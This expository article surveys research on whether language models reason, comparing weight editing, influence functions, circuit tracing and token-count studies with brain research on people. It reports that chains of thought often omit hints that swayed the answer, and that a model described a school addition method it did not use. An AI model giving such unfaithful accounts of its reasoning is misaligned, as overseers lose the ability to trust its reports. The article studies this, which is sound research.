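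The edit impaired arithmetic as well as memorisation. In one example, the model had to add up the sheep in three cities. After the edit it wrote the same steps as before and correctly found 20, 80 and 160 sheep, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised sums, or that exact calculation may need weights with few other uses. They concede that low-curvature components could contain precise and sophisticated structure. Curvature therefore measures how widely a model uses a component, not whether the component takes part in reasoning.

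The high score for logic also needs careful interpretation because it counts final answers. In an example that the paper presents as improved reasoning, the edited model correctly evaluates "False or not (True) and False" as False. But along the way it wrongly evaluates "False or not (True)" as True. The final answer is still correct because "and False" makes the result False either way, so by the definition used here, the steps did not support the conclusion.

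### Tracing answers to training documents

Instead of dividing up the weights, researchers can ask which training texts an answer depends on. The exact method would be to remove a document, train the model again and compare the two models' probabilities for the answer. This is far too expensive to do for millions of documents, so researchers estimate the result with influence functions. For a model with only one parameter, the estimate is proportional to

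influence = *a* × *d* / *h*

Here *a* is how fast the log probability of the answer rises as the parameter increases, *d* is the same quantity for the document, and *h* is the curvature of the loss over all the training data. If *a* and *d* have the same sign, learning the document made the answer more likely. High curvature reduces the influence because moving the parameter would sharply raise the loss on the rest of the data. For a model with billions of parameters, the calculation needs approximations much like those Merullo's team used.

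In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) applied this to two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. For each model they took 40 factual questions and 40 mathematical ones, such as calculating (7 − 4) × 7 or finding the slope of a line through two points. They then ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on each answer, including its written steps.

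| | 7B model | 35B model |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 documents | 55% | 30% |
| Mathematical questions with the answer in the top 500 documents | Two questions | None |
| Slope questions with a method for finding slopes in the top 100 documents | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the team did find answers to single steps in the sample, but in documents that ranked below the top 500. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence others with different numbers, whereas different factual questions mostly depended on different documents. Questions that looked similar but required no calculation mostly didn't show this pattern. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models had learned procedures from texts that demonstrate them, often in computer code.

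The models might still have retrieved their answers from documents outside the researchers' 2.5 billion tokens, which were a small sample of the training data. The researchers think this is unlikely for such simple sums, and the shared influence across different numbers supports them. Influence estimates are also better at detecting dependence on a few texts than on many. If "3 × 7 = 21" appears in a hundred thousand documents, removing any one of them would change almost nothing, so a model could have memorised the product without any document ranking high.

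This may help reconcile the study with the result on curvature. A model could learn the plan of a calculation from worked examples but recall the individual sums.

Researchers can also choose the training data in advance. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) describes models first trained on sequences generated by explicit algorithms. The kind of sequence affected which algorithmic skills improved, and the researchers then looked inside the models for the structures responsible. This tests cause and effect more directly than an influence estimate, although the models and tasks are simpler.

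### How a model added two numbers

Neither method shows what happens between a question and its answer. In March 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which traced that process in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a more readable substitute for the model's internal computation, used it to map which features affected which others, and checked parts of the map by changing those features in the model itself.

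When the model added 36 and 59, it used two paths at once. One estimated the sum, and the other computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. If the estimate put the sum between 88 and 97, for example, the answer would have to be 95, the only number in that range that ends in 5.

When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and adding the tens. It had presumably learned this explanation from texts about addition. The explanation didn't match the model's own procedure, just as some of the reasons people give for their choices are false. But the procedure was still more than recall of the answer, because the estimate and the last digit are intermediate results that support the conclusion.

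Anthropic's researchers said that tracing gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even a successful trace covers only part of the computation. Each path may still look up stored results for familiar digits, so tracing can show that a model goes through certain steps without showing how it carries out each one.

Experimenters can test self-reports more strictly if they control what there is to report. Quanta Magazine's *What's up in Large language models* describes research from late 2026 in which experimenters inject "thoughts" directly into a model to investigate its capacity for introspection. Because they know what they inserted, they can compare it with the model's report.

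### Whether the written steps matter

A chain of thought can help to produce the answer, unlike an explanation given afterwards, but it can still leave out what decided the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions, then checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint when it had evidently changed the answer. On average, it did so 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

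An incomplete chain of thought may still contain steps that the answer depends on. The simplest test is to remove the chain. Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, shortened, lengthened or removed the chain of thought of GPT-OSS-120B, an open reasoning model. This had minimal effect on accuracy in five of six tasks, so the written steps were mostly unnecessary for those tasks, perhaps because a single pass through the model's layers was enough. Harder problems might need written steps, since a single pass has a fixed number of layers.

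Even on hard problems, long written reasoning isn't always the best use of tokens. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) reports that a model solved 34.84% of formal mathematics problems with its usual thinking and one attempt per problem. When it skipped the thinking and made several attempts, with a program to check the proofs, it solved 36.38% and generated about a quarter as many tokens. However, the model still wrote steps without the thinking, because a formal proof is itself a series of steps.

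The content of a chain of thought can matter less than expected. Karthik Valmeekam, Kaya Stechly and colleagues found in *Beyond Semantics* (2025) that models trained on traces from unrelated problems often did about as well as models trained on correct traces. Guiomar and Torre (2026) note that it is still unclear why chains of thought help at all.

A useful measure would count only the steps that an answer needs. In *Time-for-Accuracy*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues propose a measure called effective logical depth, which is based on deleting steps and checking the effect. An unchanged answer may only mean that the model recalculated what was missing, as with altering a step in the number game. The score therefore depends on how easily the model can recalculate missing steps, so a more capable model may seem to need fewer steps on the same problem.

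### Words and their roles

To reason about "the spy helped the poet", a system has to keep track of who helped whom. A list of the words isn't enough, because "the poet helped the spy" has the same words. Traditional computer programs keep track of this by putting symbols in fixed places. A language model stores long lists of numbers, with no visible places for subject and object.

One way to hide such places in numbers comes from the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky. In a small version, let "spy" be (1, 0) and "poet" be (0, 1), and use the same two lists for "subject" and "object". Multiply each word's numbers by those of its role, and add the resulting grids:

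| Sentence | Words added without roles | Words multiplied by roles, then added |
|---|---|---|
| The spy helped the poet | (1, 1) | (1, 0) over (0, 1) |
| The poet helped the spy | (1, 1) | (0, 1) over (1, 0) |

The second column can't distinguish the sentences, but the third can.

*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), which cites this work, looks for word-and-role codes inside trained models. According to The Insider's *Нейросети сами научились определять роли членов предложения для «понимания» текста*, the researchers fitted a formula that combines each word with its role, used it to encode a text, and replaced the model's own representation with the result. If the model behaved as before, the formula had captured what the model used.

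This worked for several small networks and seven large language models. With the substitute representations, GPT-OSS did almost as well as usual on arithmetic, logic, running code and grammar. The largest difference was 2.36%, in arithmetic. The researchers could also edit meanings. When they moved "clever" from the object to the subject in the model's representation of "the spy helped the clever poet", the model behaved as if it had read "the clever spy helped the poet". Such edits worked about 90% of the time. The formula also worked for combinations of words and roles that were not used to fit it, so the models had not simply stored each combination separately.

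The match is only approximate. A second network, trained to recover sentences from GPT-OSS's representations, did better with the formula's cleaner versions than with the originals, in one case 96% against 71%. Newsroom America's *Yale-Led Study Offers Clues on How AI Chatbots 'Reason' Like Humans* (2026) almost certainly concerns the same study. In it, the Yale linguist Tom McCoy, who also led *Embers of Autoregression*, likens symbolic structure in models to a pointillist painting, in which the dots form a pattern only from a distance.

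These results count against the claim that a system trained on word statistics has only associations between words. They show that the model has something on which reasoning steps could operate, but not that it reasons, since a model could keep perfect track of who did what while reciting a story.

Brains seem to give more weight than language models do to the roles in a sentence, meaning who did what to whom. Infobae's *Un estudio con resonancias cerebrales encontró que los chatbots de IA* (2026) reports on a study by James Fodor, Carsten Murawski and Shinsuke Suzuki. They scanned the brains of 30 people who read 108 sentences, some of which differed mainly in those roles. Eight language models treated sentences with reversed roles as more alike than people did, and more alike than the brain scans suggested. A model that explicitly encoded the roles matched the scans better than any of the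 eight.

The two findings are compatible if models encode roles only weakly. Suppose the words make up 90% of the squared length of a representation and the roles 10%, and that reversing the roles changes only the second part, to a completely unrelated pattern. The usual similarity score for the two sentences is then 0.9. If each part made up half, the score would be 0.5. Another part of the system could read the roles correctly in both cases. A low similarity to the brain therefore doesn't mean the model lacks the information or can't use it.

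### Reasoning without language areas

Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson argued in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (2024) that people don't reason in language. If they did, a machine that had mastered language might have mastered reasoning with it. Relatively little of the evidence had come from logic, and Kean, Fung and colleagues tested logical reasoning in two ways in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning reveals that the language of thought is not natural language* (2026).

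They first located each participant's language areas, which respond more strongly to sentences than to lists of made-up words. In the scanner, participants then had to find rules such as "copy the last number to the front", which turns 5, 7 into 7, 5, 7 and 6, 8 into 8, 6, 8. They also judged easier and harder deductions. Given "if it is raining, the street is wet", most people readily infer from rain that the street is wet, but find it harder to infer from a dry street that it isn't raining. The wording is almost the same, so a stronger response to the harder problem should reflect deduction more than reading.

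The language areas responded little or not at all to these extra demands. Finding rules engaged a network that is active in many difficult tasks, while deduction engaged areas outside both that network and the language areas.

The team also tested two people who had lost much of their brain's language areas to strokes or other injuries. Both performed at or below chance when they had to understand sentences, but they could still find number rules, and they scored 26 and 25 out of 30 on a test of visual patterns. These two cases are strong evidence that adults can use language and reasoning separately. Other studies have found that people with worse aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage, also tend to do worse on cognitive tasks, but this may be because a large injury can damage several abilities at once. The experiment doesn't show whether a child needs language to learn to reason.

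The brain evidence is also of little use for understanding models. How the brain separates language from logic doesn't determine what a network can learn from text, and a network could develop its own separate parts for each. An active brain area also doesn't show which procedure a person is using, because the same area might be active whether they derive a rule or remember it from an earlier puzzle.

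### Time and tokens

In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, Andrea de Varda and colleagues (2025) compared people's reaction times with the number of tokens a model writes before its answer. They used seven types of problem, according to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*. Arithmetic took people the least time and models the fewest tokens, and ARC puzzles, which involve working out how a coloured grid changes, took the most of both.

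In *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, Hu and Wang (2026) compared the number of tokens DeepSeek-R1 used on problems with the time people took. The correlation averaged 0.57 across problems of the same type, so token counts accounted for roughly a third of the variation in people's times within a type (0.57² ≈ 0.32). The correlation across types was 0.97, but it rests on seven data points. It was about 0.89 when Hu and Wang left out the ARC puzzles and tested two GPT-OSS models.

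The finding extends to other tasks. *AI reasoning effort predicts human decision time in content moderation* (Davidson, 2025) found that the length of three models' chains of thought predicted how long people took to make moderation decisions. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) found a similar match in tasks that involved finding the best explanation for something, and people and models tended to make similar errors.

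Vankov and colleagues object that a correlation doesn't show a shared process. Another critic, Dujmović, makes the same point about models and people by comparing them to a bird and a car, which both take longer to reach a more distant town but travel in different ways. Vankov's team suggests that models may have learned from examples in which harder problems came with longer solutions. In their test, GPT-OSS-120B wrote about as much when adding two-digit numbers as one-digit ones, although people took longer on the two-digit numbers.

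Hu and Wang tested more arithmetic problems and got a different result. In 47 of 48 comparisons between easier and harder versions, such as sums with and without carrying, the models wrote more for the harder version. The exception involved the number of digits, and some of the differences were too small to be statistically reliable. Carrying reliably slowed people down when the sums were in figures but not when they were in words, and the larger model showed much the same pattern. This similarity is better evidence than a general correlation because it concerns a specific feature of the problems, not just their overall difficulty.

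Another of Hu and Wang's results is weaker. They changed the models' effort setting, found that the match with people stayed the same, and concluded that the match was set during training. But the setting barely changed how much the models wrote on arithmetic problems and had only modest effects elsewhere. By their own criterion, an unchanged match is uninformative when the manipulation fails. Their statistical tests were also inconclusive.

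They also cite a study relevant to Vankov's explanation. Models that learned by imitating other models' written reasoning had an average correlation of 0.34 with people's times, compared with 0.64 for the models they imitated. If copying long solutions to hard problems were enough to produce the correlation, the imitators should have matched people more closely.

De Varda and his co-authors have replied that they claim a match in how effort is allocated, not in the algorithm. That claim is easier to defend. According to MIT News, de Varda has observed that traces often contain errors or nonsense even when the answer is right, and he infers that the computation probably takes place outside language.

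An effect that difficulty alone doesn't predict would be a stronger sign of similarity. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) found that chains of thought can make models do worse on tasks where deliberate thinking makes people do worse. They caution that the parallel is imperfect.

Researchers can also study how processing unfolds within a single forward pass. *Linking forward-pass dynamics in Transformers and real-time human processing* (2025) follows how a model's internal signals change from layer to layer. The Decoder's *Transformer models show surprising parallels to human thinking, study finds* describes comparisons of these signals with people's reaction times, typing corrections and mouse movements. For example, if a person's mouse first drifts towards a wrong answer, the model's early layers might also favour that answer. Because layers have no fixed duration,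 this method also compares patterns rather than amounts.

### Instruments that don't match

Each way of looking inside a model has some counterpart in research on people, but a much cruder one.

| With a model | With a person | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Remove chosen weight components | Study the effects of a brain injury | Nobody chooses the injury, and it affects many functions at once |
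| Estimate the influence of each training document | Ask about schooling, or teach something new | Nobody has a full record of what a person has seen and heard |
| Replace one internal representation with another | Stimulate a brain area with magnetic pulses | A pulse disturbs a great many neurons and can't insert a chosen meaning |
| Count tokens before the answer | Time the answer | Tokens and seconds have no exchange rate |

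The last row comes closest to a common measure, but a correlation doesn't depend on the absolute amounts. If a model wrote ten times as many tokens on every problem, its correlation with people's times would be the same. The correlation shows whether the same problems are demanding for people and models, but not which of them reasons more.

More precise brain research would not remove this difficulty by itself. Suppose a model keeps 70% of its arithmetic ability after an edit and a patient keeps 70% after a stroke. The model's figure depends on which layers the researchers edited and on their decision to keep 60% of the curvature, while the patient's depends on where the stroke happened. Putting the two on one scale would require a theory of how much damage to a network equals how much damage to a brain, and no such theory exists yet.

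Experimenters can compare people and models more evenly on training data by inventing a task that is new to both, such as arithmetic with made-up rules, and choosing every example each one sees. They could then test which examples a learner depends on by leaving out different ones for different groups. But the people would still bring years of schooling to the task, and the model would bring its training on other texts. Experimenters can search only those texts.
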